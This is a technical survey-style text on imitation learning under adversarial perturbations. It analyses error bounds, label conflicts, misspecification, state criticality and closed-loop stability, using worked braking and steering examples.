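Disagreement matters to a user of the learner only because it raises the cost J(π∘f). The performance difference lemma converts disagreement into a difference in cost.

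Let Q_max be the largest size of the expert's cost-to-go. For probabilistic policies, the extra cost from the learner's choice at step t in state s is

Σ_a [ π(a | f(s)) − π_e(a | s) ] · Q_t(s, a)
≤ Q_max · Σ_a | π(a | f(s)) − π_e(a | s) |.

The last sum is twice the total variation distance between the two action distributions. If D is the total variation distance, adding up the H steps gives

J(π∘f) − J(π_e) ≤ 2 · Q_max · Σ_t E[ D(π(f(s_t)), π_e(s_t)) ] = 2 · H · Q_max · δ(π, f).

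The factor H appears because the lemma adds one term per step, while δ(π, f) is an average over steps. If δ were the total disagreement over a run, the bound would be 2·Q_max·δ, but ε_rl and ε_e would also have to be totals, and these totals normally grow with H. In Kakade and Langford's discounted version of the lemma, 1/(1 − γ) replaces H, where γ is the discount factor.

The bound fails without the factor H. Suppose each wrong action costs 1, each right one costs nothing, and no action affects the next state. The expert's cost is then zero and Q_max = 1. A learner that errs in 10% of 1,000 steps has a total cost of 100. The formula 2·Q_max·δ gives 0.2, which is too low, and multiplying it by H = 1,000 gives 200.

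The bound has the same form as the one Li and Zhang use for imitation without an adversary, where the extra cost is at most H times the average imitation loss. They weight each wrong action by μ, which limits how much a single deviation can change the expert's cost-to-go and is essentially u from the kart example. Their bound gives H·u·δ for the attacked learner when disagreements are counted as 0 or 1.

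For most tasks, u is a much better constant than Q_max because it includes only the cost that the wrong action adds, whereas Q_max also includes the cost that the expert would incur anyway. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) calls a limit of this kind the recoverability parameter.

For a walking robot, the choice between Q_max and u determines whether the bound is informative. Such tasks usually give a reward at every step, and the same derivation then bounds the lost reward. Q_max is at least the expert's expected reward for the whole run, because that is its expected future reward at the start. If rewards are never negative, the learner cannot lose more than this amount. With H = 1,000, the bound 2·H·Q_max·δ is therefore informative only if δ is below 0.0005, or one wrong action in 2,000. With u in place of Q_max, a disagreement rate of a few per cent may be tolerable if the expert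 could recover quickly from each mistake.

When policies are deterministic and actions are continuous, δ measured in total variation would be close to 1 for any realistic learner, so the bound has to use a distance in action units, as in the kart example.

### The experiments

Wang and colleagues tested ARIL on several simulated control tasks from the DM Control Suite. They report that it was more robust than other imitation learning methods under both sensory and physical attacks, though the theorem covers only sensory attacks.

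Even there, the theorem does not fully explain the result, because an expert for such tasks is unlikely to be invariant. If an adversary can shift the joint angles of a walking body, an invariant expert would have to ignore them. But a leg can have the same velocity in the air and on the ground, and a useful controller will push only when the leg is on the ground. An expert that uses the joint angles to distinguish these cases has some positive sensitivity to the adversary's shifts.

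Independent evidence shows that policies for simulated bodies can be very sensitive to changes in the state. Zhang and colleagues attacked standard reinforcement-learning policies with an adversary that could shift every coordinate of the state. On HalfCheetah, a body that runs in a vertical plane, the average reward fell from 7,117 to −660, which means that the attack made the body run backwards. On Ant, which has four legs, it fell from 5,687 to −872. An invariant policy would have taken the same actions and lost no reward. These policies were not ARIL's experts, so ε_e in ARIL's experiments cannot be calculated from these results, but they make it unsafe to assume that ε_e is small.

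The expert is available throughout training to label each clean state s, so measuring its sensitivity takes only one more query per state, for π_e(f_i(s)). This gives the sensitivity in exactly the states that the proof uses.

The second gap between theorem and experiment is the strength of the attack. A trained adversary gives only a lower bound on the possible damage, because a better one may do more. In Zhang and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment, the strongest earlier attack reduced the policy's reward to 489, while their own adversary reduced it to −660. They put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing their adversary, because a neural network trained by reinforcement learning may not find the best attack. Later that year, Sun and colleagues reported an attack that did more damage than existing methods in a range of simulated bodies and Atari games.

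An adversary that maximises disagreement is also a flawed test because it may cause many harmless errors instead of a few serious ones. On a wide, straight stretch of track, it could make a kart steer wrongly at every step without causing a fall, while a single wrong turn that sends the kart over the edge would count as only one error. The theorem still holds, because a bound on the largest possible disagreement also covers the adversary that causes the greatest cost. In an experiment, though, even an adversary that maximises disagreement perfectly can lead to an underestimate of the greatest cost.

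A policy trained against one adversary may have learned to resist mainly that kind of adversary. Zhang and colleagues trained policies by alternating between policy and adversary, much as ARIL does but with rewards instead of an expert. They then attacked each policy with six types of attack, including hundreds of separately trained adversaries, and recorded the worst result. For a network without memory, the reward on HalfCheetah fell from 5,417 to 2,170, still far better than the standard policy's −660. On Ant it fell from 4,894 to 33, which means the policy hardly moved forward. Policies were much more resistant when the network had a memory of earlier inputs and was penalised for reacting strongly to small changes. With both, the reward on Ant fell only from 5,359 to 3,765.

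ARIL's results are still evidence for the training method, because a learner's performance under attack directly measures its behavior and does not depend on what the expert would have done with a perturbed state. DAgger is the most informative comparison because it also queries the expert in states that the learner reaches, so any difference between the two probably comes from training under attack, with perturbed inputs and clean labels. Good performance under a strong attack would also indicate that label conflicts are mild at the chosen ε. If the adversary could often make states that need very different actions look alike, a learner without memory could not perform well against an adversary that exploited this, however it was trained.

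## How a non-robust expert weakens the worst-case bound

If the expert is not invariant, ARIL's theorem adds ε_e to the bound on the learner's disagreement with the expert. No training method can remove the part of that disagreement that comes from label conflicts. The perturbations considered here are sensory, and the learner is memoryless, so it acts on the current input alone.

### Errors that no memoryless learner can avoid

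Suppose some input m lies within ε of two clean states, s and s′. On a line, such an input exists whenever the states are at most 2ε apart. If the expert's actions in s and s′ differ, the two states have a label conflict. A learner shown m takes the same action whether the clean state is s or s′.

Let w and w′ be the shares of its steps that the learner spends in s and s′. By the triangle inequality, every action a satisfies

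w · D(a, π_e(s)) + w′ · D(a, π_e(s′)) ≥ min(w, w′) · D(π_e(s), π_e(s′)).

With discrete actions, D is 0 or 1, so the pair adds at least min(w, w′) to the learner's error rate. With continuous actions and w = w′, the learner's average error over the two states is at least half the difference between the expert's two actions. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the inequality holds for every action the learner might pick. The bounds from different pairs can be added together if no state belongs to two pairs.

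If the expert is a program that brakes below 20 m, the adversary can shift the reading by up to 1 m, and distances are uniform between 0 and 100 m, then a learner that applies the expert's rule to the reading can err between 19 and 21 m, which is 2% of the states. No other learner can do better in the worst case. For each distance d between 18 and 20 m, the adversary can add 1 m to d and subtract 1 m from d + 2, so both read d + 1. The expert brakes at d but not at d + 2, so any response to that reading is wrong for one of them. These pairs cover 4% of the states, so every learner errs on at least 2%. The adversary can do this without knowing anything about the learner.

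The steering program gives a continuous example. With k = 0.5 per metre and ε = 0.1 m, the adversary can make two offsets 0.2 m apart look the same. The expert's steering differs by 0.1 between them, so the learner's average error over the pair is at least 0.05. If the offsets are uniform between −2 and 2 m, such pairs cover the whole range, so the same bound applies to the average over all offsets. A copy of the steering program is never off by more than 0.05, so no learner has a lower worst-case average error than the copy.

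Copying the expert's rule is not always the best response, however. Suppose the car spends half its steps at distances spread evenly over 0 to 20 m and the other half at distances spread evenly over 20 to 100 m. The expert's rule can then go wrong in 1/20 of the near steps and 1/80 of the far ones, or 3.1% of all steps. A learner that brakes below 21 m never misses a near obstacle and can go wrong only between 20 and 22 m, which is 1.25% of all steps. Here ε_e is 3.1% under the attack that most affects the expert, so it is an upper bound on the unavoidable error, not its exact value. The higher threshold also makes the learner brake wrongly between 20 and 21 m when nobody tampers with the reading, which is an error in 0.6% of steps.

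No threshold or other rule can improve on 1.25%. This follows from a theorem that Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal proved in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019). Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. In the braking example, the task is to move the distances at which the expert brakes onto those at which it does not. A move is free if the adversary can make the two distances look alike, and costs 1 otherwise. If both kinds of state are equally likely, the cheapest plan costs

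1 − 2 · (lowest possible error rate under attack).

Of the far distances, 2.5% lie between 20 and 22 m, and there are more than enough near distances within 2 m to match them. The optimal plan therefore moves 2.5% at zero cost and has a total cost of 0.975, which gives a lowest error rate of 1.25%. The theorem does not apply directly to the uniform example, because the expert brakes in only 20% of the states, but the pairing argument does not require the two actions to be equally common.

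Bhagoji and colleagues point out that, for a finite set of states, their theorem is essentially a classical result about matchings. An engineer can apply the same idea to a recording by linking every two recorded states that have different expert actions and that the adversary could make look alike, then finding the largest set of links in which no state appears twice. The number of links in that set divided by the number of recorded states is a lower bound on any memoryless learner's worst-case error rate on the recording. With only two possible actions, such a learner can achieve this bound. A sparse recording contains few linked pairs, so it can make the task look easier than it is.

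Bhagoji and colleagues computed their bound for three image datasets and found that robustly trained networks made more errors than the minimum it set. The gap widened as the adversary's budget grew, especially on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Label conflicts therefore explained only part of those networks' errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also uses optimal transport to find a lower bound on the error of any classifier, and derives explicit bounds from the geometry of high-dimensional data.

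### The adversary also affects which states occur

The 2% in the uniform example depends on how often the car is near 20 m, which an attack can change. Suppose the expert would join a motorway ahead of a lorry, but a false reading makes the learner brake a moment early. The learner then joins behind the lorry and follows it at about 20 m for half of the run.

The learner copies the expert's rule and closes the gap whenever it does not brake. As before, the adversary adds 1 m to distances between 18 and 20 m and subtracts 1 m from distances between 20 and 22 m. Just below 19 m, the learner reads slightly less than 20 m and correctly brakes, but just above 19 m it reads slightly more than 20 m and wrongly closes the gap. It can therefore hover around 19 m and be wrong on about every second step. The same can happen around 21 m.

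For simplicity, this example assumes that the steps behind the lorry are spread evenly over 18 to 22 m, and the other half of the run evenly over 0 to 100 m. The learner errs on 50% of the steps behind the lorry and 2% of the others, or 26% overall. No memoryless learner with this distribution of states can do better, because 26% of the steps lie between 18 and 20 m and another 26% between 20 and 22 m. A learner that kept a 30 m gap would avoid the conflict, but it would have to brake where the expert doesn't.

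Suppose an engineer makes an estimate, η, of the expert's sensitivity from the expert's own recordings, which contain no stretch behind the lorry. If the recorded distances are uniform, η is 2%, while ε_e in the attacked run is 26%. Over 1,000 steps, the engineer would expect 20 wrong actions, but the learner would make 260.

The estimate can be corrected only if the two distributions overlap enough. If the attacked learner is at most c times as likely as the expert to be in any set of states, then ε_e ≤ c · η. In the example, c is 13 because the attacked learner spends 52% of its steps between 18 and 22 m and the expert only 4%. But c has no upper limit if the attack can lead the learner into states that the expert never visits.

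### Growth with the horizon

How much these errors hurt performance depends on the length of the run and on where the engineer measures the error rate. In interactive imitation, the engineer can measure the error rate p_f in the states the learner reaches, so the earlier bound of H · u · p_f applies. For fixed p_f and u, this bound grows linearly with the horizon H.

With recordings alone, the engineer knows only p_E, the share of the expert's own states in which π(f(s)) differs from π_e(s). To turn p_E into a bound, follow the expert through a run and check at each step whether the attacked learner would have done the same. The probability of at least one disagreement is at most H · p_E. Given the same chance events in the environment, the learner's run is identical to the expert's until the first disagreement. After that, the learner may incur the largest possible total cost, R, so

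J(π∘f) − J(π_e) ≤ R · H · p_E.

If the per-step cost can be as high as 1, R can be as large as H and the bound grows with H². *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* gives this classical bound for a clone on clean inputs. The argument works for any policy, including π∘f. For a perfect copy of the expert, p_E equals η.

In the motorway example, with H = R = 1,000 and η = 0.02, the quadratic bound is 20,000, which is correct but useless because the total cost cannot exceed 1,000. Using η in the linear formula with u = 1 would give only 20, but that formula requires the error rate in the states that the attacked learner visits. If each of the 260 wrong actions costs 1, the true extra cost is 260, or 13 times the linear estimate.

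The bound can also be quadratic in H when the learner interacts with the expert, because u can be as large as H if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run.

On clean inputs, cloning can do better than the classical analysis suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a learner for giving the expert's action a low probability. For a deterministic expert, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows only linearly with H if the learner's class contains the expert and the same parameters are used at every step. Without further assumptions about the class, no interactive method can improve on this in general. Consistent with this analysis, the learner's shortfall in the paper's simulated walker experiments did not grow with H after the rewards were adjusted for the length of the run.

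But these results rely on realizability, which the experiments ensured by giving the learner the expert's network architecture. If every policy in the class disagrees with the expert on at least a fraction ε_apx of the expert's states, the classical bound for cloning gains a term proportional to R · H · ε_apx. According to the paper, this dependence is tight in general.

### A sensitive expert as a case of misspecification

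Suppose the adversary's function f is fixed before training. A learner choosing a policy π from a class Π can then behave only like one of the composites π∘f. If f creates a label conflict, none of these composites reproduces the expert. The problem is then *misspecified*, meaning that the learner's class lacks the behaviour to be learned.

Misspecification often arises because the expert and the learner observe different things. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human driver who understands a hand gesture at a junction that the car's perception system cannot recognise. More data or computation does not remove this error. Since the learner must make some mistakes, it has to interact with the environment to find out which ones are serious.

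In principle, a learner can provably come close to the best policy available. When the dynamics are known, the method STILE does this by choosing, from a finite class, the policy whose states and actions best match the expert's. Its shortfall in reward is at most 3/(1 − γ) times the distance between the expert's distribution of states and actions and that of the closest policy in the class, plus sampling error. As in the discounted version of the performance difference lemma, 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the horizon.

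Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' more practical method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the demonstrations and trains the learner to earn it. To save time, training restarts the learner from states in the expert's recordings. They show that this avoids quadratic growth under a condition on how well the learner's class can improve on its current policy in the expert's states. But a misspecified learner may be unable to reach those states, or to carry on from them as the expert would. They therefore recommend adding restarts from states that good policies in the learner's class can reach. The same change may help a learner under attack, since in the motorway example the expert's recordings contain nothing from behind the lorry.

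Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask how much worse a learned policy can be than the best one in a misspecified class. They compare whole runs, using the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions of runs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no run in common. A method has approximation factor K if

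(learned policy's squared distance) ≤ K · (best policy's squared distance) + sampling error.

A constant K is possible in principle, so misspecification need not become more damaging as runs get longer. But the method that achieves it has to compare every pair of policies over whole runs, which is impractical for large classes. For cloning with the logarithmic loss, K is roughly H · log W, where W is an upper bound on the ratio between the expert's probability of taking a given action and that of any policy in the class.

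In the worst case, K is at least proportional to H for any method that minimises a sum of separate losses for each step, and for some interactive methods. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this with a task in which the best policy's squared distance is only 2⁻ᴴ. For H = 20 that is about one in a million, so multiplying it by 20 still leaves a tiny error. For the logarithmic loss, they give a stronger example in which the learned policy's distance grows with H until it reaches a constant.

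The positive results carry over to a known, fixed f because each π∘f is an ordinary policy in the unperturbed environment. Cloning from pairs (f(s), π_e(s)) is then cloning with a misspecified policy class. Separate guarantees for each f do not cover a worst-case adversary, which chooses f after seeing the learner. The lower bounds apply only by analogy, because they concern specially constructed tasks and policy classes, and the classes that arise from perturbed inputs may behave differently.

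Even with a fixed f, guarantees about whole runs can be uninformative. In the earlier example, the car approaches an obstacle at 10 m/s and moves 2 m per step. Suppose it is at distances d + 2 and d on successive steps, where d is between 18 and 20 m, and the adversary makes both read d + 1. Any memoryless learner brakes on this reading with the same probability β each time, so it matches the expert at both steps with probability β(1 − β), which is at most 1/4. It therefore departs from the expert in at least three quarters of such approaches, and its squared Hellinger distance from the expert is at least 1. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* bounds how much more the learner can lose than the expert by 4R times this squared distance. The bound is therefore at least 4R here, although the learner can lose at most R.

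### Different actions that do little harm

In that approach to the obstacle, the learner may have braked only one step early or late. If the car brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. A learner that starts braking one step late still has at least 16 m left, so it stops at least 6 m before the obstacle. A high rate of disagreement would then exaggerate the danger.

Braking one step late matters more at 13 m/s. The car needs 16.9 m to stop and covers 2.6 m per step. The expert always starts braking with at least 17.4 m left and stops in time. Suppose the distance is 19.2 m and the adversary makes it read 20.2 m. The learner does not brake until the next step, at 16.6 m, and hits the obstacle at walking pace. Braking a metre early would have delayed the car only slightly.

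A measure that only counts disagreements treats braking late and braking early as equally bad. If distances are uniformly distributed, every braking threshold between 19 and 21 m has the same worst-case error rate of 2%. The adversary can only make the learner brake late if the threshold is 19 m, and only early if it is 21 m. An engineer who knows how harmful each mistake is would choose 21 m, but the expert's labels do not contain that information.

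The pairing bound can take costs into account. For two states that the adversary can make look the same, the lowest extra cost that a learner can achieve is

min_a { w · [Q(s, a) − Q(s, π_e(s))] + w′ · [Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, π_e(s′))] },

where Q is the expert's cost-to-go at the step in question. This can be close to zero if one action is safe in both states, even when the expert's actions differ completely. The bound H · u · p_f misses this because it charges every disagreement at the highest price that occurs anywhere.

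### Which states are critical

Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, estimate how much a small action error matters in each state. Their State Criticality Measure (SCRIM) starts with a cloned policy, which stays fixed. An adversary learns by reinforcement learning to add a small error to each of the clone's actions so that the task fails. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate F(s, a), which is higher when taking action a in state s makes failure more likely. The score of a demonstrated state is

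F(s, π_e(s) + v(s)) − F(s, π_e(s)),

where v(s) is the error chosen by the adversary. It measures how much the worst small error found would raise the risk of failure if the robot otherwise took the expert's action.

When a robot arm picks up a hammer, the score peaks just before the grasp, as the gripper lines up with the handle. A small error then can make the hammer slip and fall. While the arm is still reaching, the robot can usually correct an error of the same size.

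Ciftci and colleagues tested whether the scores predict where errors matter. They let the adversary act only in the highest-scoring states and compared the damage with what it caused when acting equally often in random states. They also trained new clones with more weight on high-scoring states.

| Task | Success with ordinary → weighted cloning | Loss of success, attack in critical states | Loss of success, attack in random states |
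|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 68% → 91% | 13 points | 6 points |
| Turning a tap | 39% → 47% | 13 points | 4 points |
| Inserting a peg | 26% → 25% | 13 points | 6 points |
| Hammering a nail | 61% → 83% | 20 points | 1 point |
| Stacking cubes, physical robot | 56% → 76% | – | – |
| Hanging up tape, physical robot | 56% → 88% | – | – |

The adversary acted in 5% of the steps for cubes and taps, 10% for the hammer and 30% for the peg. In all four simulated tasks, it did at least twice as much damage in critical states as in random ones. This is good evidence that the scores identify states where errors matter, but the scores depend on a well-trained critic. With a critic saved halfway through training, attacks in critical states did more harm than attacks in random states only on the hammering task.

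The benefit of weighting is less consistent. It did not improve peg insertion, where the ordinary clone's errors were not concentrated in critical states. The physical tests ran each policy only 25 times, so the improvement in cube stacking, from 14 successes to 19, could be chance. The improvement in hanging up tape, from 14 to 22, is more convincing. Proximity to the object was a poor measure of criticality, and giving more weight to states in which the gripper was close cut the average simulated success rate from 48.5% to 2%.

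Ciftci and colleagues perturbed actions and not inputs, and did not measure how the expert would respond to a perturbed input. Their theory nevertheless suggests how to combine criticality with the expert's sensitivity. Let κ(s) be the idealised criticality score and b the largest allowed action error. In terms of discounted costs, they prove that

J(π) − J(π_e) ≤ (1/((1 − γ)b²)) · E[ κ(s) · |π(s) − π_e(s)|² ] + smaller terms,

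where the average is over the expert's states. Replacing π with π∘f extends this to sensory perturbations. If the learner is a perfect copy of the expert, the squared term becomes the square of the expert's own sensitivity, so sensitivity in a state with κ(s) near zero adds almost nothing to the bound.

Averaging over the expert's states only moves the motorway problem into κ, because that score depends on what the *learner* would do after the error. For π∘f, the score has to include the continuing attack, so a state counts as critical if the adversary can lead the learner into trouble from there. The theorem also assumes that costs change smoothly with the action and that the expert's action is locally optimal. Braking that is either on or off violates the smoothness assumption, and contact between a gripper and an object may too. The theorem is meant to motivate SCRIM and does not provide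 a guarantee for the trained scores.

In precise manipulation, experts are probably sensitive in the states where errors have serious consequences, because lining up a gripper means responding to small differences in position. Even very small errors can cause failure. When Ciftci and colleagues added random errors of at most 0.005 to every action in cube stacking, on a scale from −1 to 1, success fell from 72% to 24%. Braking early is safe when the distance is uncertain, but there is no similarly safe action for a gripper that must close now when the handle could be slightly to its left or right.

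## When the perturbation moves the state itself

Invariance protects a learner from false readings, but it is the wrong requirement when a gust has actually pushed the car towards the kerb, because the driver should then steer back.

### The same shift as a false reading and as a push

Let x be a car's distance to the right of the centre of a steeply cambered road. If nobody steers, the car slides outwards and its distance from the centre doubles at every step. Steering adds a_t to the next position:

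x_{t+1} = 2·x_t + a_t.

The expert steers by the rule π_e(x) = −1.5·x. Without perturbations, this gives x_{t+1} = 0.5·x_t, so the expert halves the distance at every step.

An adversary now adds the same amount d to x at every step. A sensory perturbation leaves the car at x, while a physical one moves it to x + d. The learner sees x + d in both cases. It can apply the expert's rule to what it sees, which gives −1.5·(x + d), or take the action the expert would have chosen at x, which is −1.5·x.

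If the reading is false and the learner applies the expert's rule to it, the next position is 2x − 1.5(x + d) = 0.5x − 1.5d. The car settles where the next position equals the current one, at x = −3d. The other three cases work the same way:

| | Expert's rule applied to x + d | Expert's action for x |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | x_{t+1} = 0.5·x_t − 1.5d; settles 3d from the centre | x_{t+1} = 0.5·x_t; settles at the centre |
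| Physical | x_{t+1} = 0.5·x_t + 0.5d; settles d from the centre | x_{t+1} = 0.5·x_t + 2d; settles 4d from the centre |

The physical distances are those just before each push, and they become 2d and 5d just after it. If d = 10 cm, the response that keeps the car exactly on the centre line despite a false reading leaves it 40 cm off the line in a real wind, while the expert's rule leaves it 10 cm off.

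No invariant expert could do this task. It would have to take the same action a in every state, and the car's distance from the point −a would then double at every step.

### What ARIL's labels teach after a push

ARIL stores the pair (f(s), π_e(s)) under both kinds of attack, so the label is always the expert's action for the state before the perturbation. On the cambered road, the pair is (x + d, −1.5x). The right-hand column of the table shows how a learner that fits these pairs perfectly behaves.

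A policy that agrees perfectly with its labels loses no performance under a sensory attack, but there is no such guarantee under a physical attack. Suppose a car starts at the centre, with a kerb 2.5d to the right. If it follows the expert's rule, it is at d after the first push and 1.5d after the second, and it never reaches 2d. If it follows ARIL's labels, it is at d after the first push and 3d after the second, so it has hit the kerb even though its measured disagreement with the labels is still zero.

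The performance difference lemma does not rule this out, because it compares two policies in the same world. The expert's cost-to-go in the lemma assumes that nobody pushes the car. For a fixed f, the lemma becomes valid again if we treat the pushes as part of the dynamics. Write J_f for the expected cost in the pushed world. Then

J_f(π) = J_f(π_e) + [ J_f(π) − J_f(π_e) ].

The bracket is small if the learner matches the expert's action in the state it is actually in, π_e(f(s)), and if single mistakes do not add too much cost under the pushes. Ordinary DAgger collects these labels if the engineer runs it with the pushes switched on. The term J_f(π_e) is the cost of the expert's own driving in the wind, which the learner cannot remove by copying the expert more closely.

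ARIL can also give the same state conflicting labels. A car pushed from 0.9 m to 1 m gets the label −1.35, and one pushed from 1.1 m to 1 m gets −1.65. The learner observes the true position in both cases, and the right action is −1.5. If the two pushes are equally common, a learner with a squared loss averages the labels and happens to recover the expert's rule. If an adversary always pushes outwards, the label errors no longer cancel. The averaging may have contributed to ARIL's good results under physical attack.

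### Closed-loop stability

The cost J_f(π_e) stays low if the expert recovers from pushes. Control theory has a precise version of this property, which Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, call exponential incremental input-to-state stability. Let g be the dynamics, which they take to be deterministic, and suppose that something adds an extra input v_t to each of the expert's actions:

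s_{t+1} = g(s_t, π_e(s_t) + v_t).

Compare this with a second run that has a different start s′_1 and different extra inputs v′_t. The expert is stable if there are constants G ≥ 1 and r < 1 such that every pair of runs satisfies

|s_{t+1} − s′_{t+1}| ≤ G · r^t · |s_1 − s′_1| + G · Σ_i r^{t−i} · |v_i − v′_i|,

where i runs from 1 to t. In words, the effect of a different start fades by a fixed proportion per step, and so does the effect of every extra input. The word "incremental" means that the definition compares any two runs with each other, and not just one run with a fixed target. The expert on the cambered road satisfies it with G = 1 and r = 0.5.

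A push is equivalent to restarting the run from a slightly different state. If the adversary pushes by at most ε at every step, the effects of all past pushes add up to at most

G · r · ε / (1 − r),

measured just before the next push. For the cambered road this is ε, which agrees with the d in the table. The bound does not grow with the horizon and does not require the expert to ignore anything.

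Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, say that this condition formalises "a notion of expert robustness". This notion is very different from action invariance, because an invariant expert can be stable only if the system settles by itself. A driver who never steers could be both invariant and stable on a road shaped like a shallow bowl, but no driver can be both on the cambered road.

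Stability is also demanding, and some competent experts fail it. Two cars a millimetre apart, both driven by the program that brakes below 20 m, may start braking one step apart. At 10 m/s they stop about 2 m apart, and the difference never fades. Zhang and colleagues note that their results can be adapted to weaker versions of the condition that allow slower decay or apply only near the expert's path.

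### From a stable expert to an accurate copy

A learner's mistakes, v_t = π(s_t) − π_e(s_t) in the states it reaches, can be treated as the extra inputs in the definition, so the learner's run is an expert's run with those inputs added. If no mistake is larger than e, the learner stays within G·e/(1 − r) of the expert's unperturbed run for as long as the run lasts, which is 2e on the cambered road.

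But recordings show only the expert's states, and the learner's mistakes may grow as it leaves them. Suppose they are at most e on the expert's path and increase by at most λ for each unit of distance from it. If D is the largest distance between the two runs, then D ≤ G·(e + λD)/(1 − r). Solving for D gives

D ≤ G·e / (1 − r − G·λ), provided that G·λ < 1 − r.

On the cambered road, λ must be below 0.5. A learner with the rule −1.2x has λ = 0.3 and still returns to the centre, because x_{t+1} = 0.8·x_t. With the rule −0.9x, λ is 0.6 and x_{t+1} = 1.1·x_t, so a displacement of 1 mm grows to almost 14 m after 100 steps. If every recorded car starts on the centre line and stays there, both rules fit the recordings perfectly, as does any other multiple of x.

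Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL*, deal with this by making the learner copy the expert's derivatives as well as its actions. The name stands for Taylor Series Imitation Learning. As *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) writes it, the loss is

Σ_j max_t ‖ ∂^j (π − π_e)(s_t) ‖,

where j runs from 0 to a chosen order p, ∂^j is the j-th derivative with respect to the state, and the states s_t come from an expert's run. With p = 0 only the actions count. With p = 1 the loss also includes the difference in slope, so the rule −0.9x has a loss of 0.6 even on recordings from the centre line. TaSIL thus penalises a learner for being less sensitive than the expert, whereas copying an invariant expert would mean learning a slope of zero.

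Pfrommer and colleagues prove that if the expert is incrementally stable, a small TaSIL loss on the expert's runs guarantees a small imitation loss on the learner's own runs. If the learner's policy class contains the expert, the bound falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Adding the TaSIL loss to ordinary cloning, DAgger and the noise-based method DART improved all three on a range of simulated bodies.

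A year earlier, Tu, Robey and colleagues showed in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021) that the expert's stability determines how strongly an imitation guarantee depends on the horizon. They measured how robustly pairs of runs converge under the expert, and added a stability constraint to cloning and to a DAgger-like algorithm. Their experiments used a simple system with adjustable stability and a simulated four-legged robot.

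Zhang and colleagues consider the practical requirements of both guarantees excessive. Tu and colleagues' constraint requires a way to certify stability. TaSIL requires information about the expert's derivatives, which a program can supply easily but a human driver can't. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* combines low-level controllers that stabilise the trajectory with targeted data augmentation.

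### Exponential errors with a stable expert

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a stable expert is not enough for ordinary cloning. Their main result has the following conditions:

- States and actions are continuous. The dynamics and the expert are deterministic, Lipschitz and smooth, meaning that their slopes also change at a limited rate.
- The system is stable in the sense defined above, both under the expert's control and with no control at all.
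- The learner receives n demonstrations without noise. It does not know the dynamics and cannot try out actions or query the expert.
- The learned policy has no memory and does not depend on the time step. Its average action is L-Lipschitz and M-smooth, and any random noise in its actions has the same distribution in every state.

For any whole numbers m ≥ 1 and q ≥ 2, let e_n = n^(−q/m). Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of tasks with m + 2 state coordinates in which some learning method has an error of at most a constant times e_n on the expert's own states. Yet for every learning method that meets the conditions, there is a task in the family with an extra cost of at least

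constant · min{ 1.05^H · e_n, 1/(M·L²) }.

The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If e_n = 1/n, a run 100 steps longer therefore needs about 130 times as many demonstrations to keep the first term the same. The growth stops once the first term reaches the second, which does not depend on the horizon. The theorem does not cover a learner that knows the dynamics, because such a learner could restrict itself to policies that stabilise the system.

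At the core of the proof are two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. For one choice of constants, and with actions a and b, they are

System 1: x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + 0.75y_t + a_t, y_{t+1} = −0.75x_t + b_t
System 2: x_{t+1} = −0.875x_t + 0.75y_t + a_t, y_{t+1} = b_t.

Both systems return to zero if the actions are zero. Each has its own expert, which brings x and y to zero in a single step. The two experts act differently when x is not zero, but the demonstrations in this part of the state space contain only states with x = 0, where both experts choose a = −0.75y and b = 0.

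A smooth learner that copies the demonstrations will act roughly as a = h·x − 0.75y near zero, where h is a number they do not determine. Each step then multiplies x by 1.5 + h in system 1 and by h − 0.875 in system 2. These factors differ by 2.375, so whatever h is, at least one has an absolute value of 1.1875 or more. In that system, any small displacement of x grows by at least 18.75% per step. The full construction supplies the displacement by starting some runs in a second region, where the expert's action follows a complicated function that the learner can estimate only to within about e_n.

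The imitation causes the instability. In system 1, y normally pulls x back towards zero, and the copied term −0.75y cancels that pull. In the paper's experiments on the full construction, a policy that output random noise avoided exponential error and did better than all the learned policies.

This doesn't contradict the favourable results for cloning with the logarithmic loss. Those results rely on the learner matching the expert's actions exactly most of the time, which is usually impossible with continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues consider 1-Lipschitz functions on [0, 1]. A learner can estimate such a function from n noiseless examples to within an error of about 1/n, but in the worst case its estimate will almost never be exactly right.

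The result is stronger if the system is unstable without control, even though the expert in these tasks is still stable. For every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, the extra cost is at least a constant times min{2^H · e_n, 1}, even if the policy uses memory or randomness. The proof needs a state dimension that grows with log H, and in one dimension a policy that reacts to its own history can avoid the exponential growth.

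### Reacting less often

A learned policy with a memory can avoid the first of these results. Many robot policies use action chunking, predicting a sequence of actions from one observation and carrying out several before observing again. Zhang and colleagues prove that this prevents exponential errors if the system is stable without control. Between observations, the system damps any displacement. The policy's reaction to the next observation can magnify what remains by only a limited factor, so a long enough chunk reduces the displacement overall. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the stability and Lipschitz constants. The distance between the learner's run and the expert's is then at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, for any horizon.

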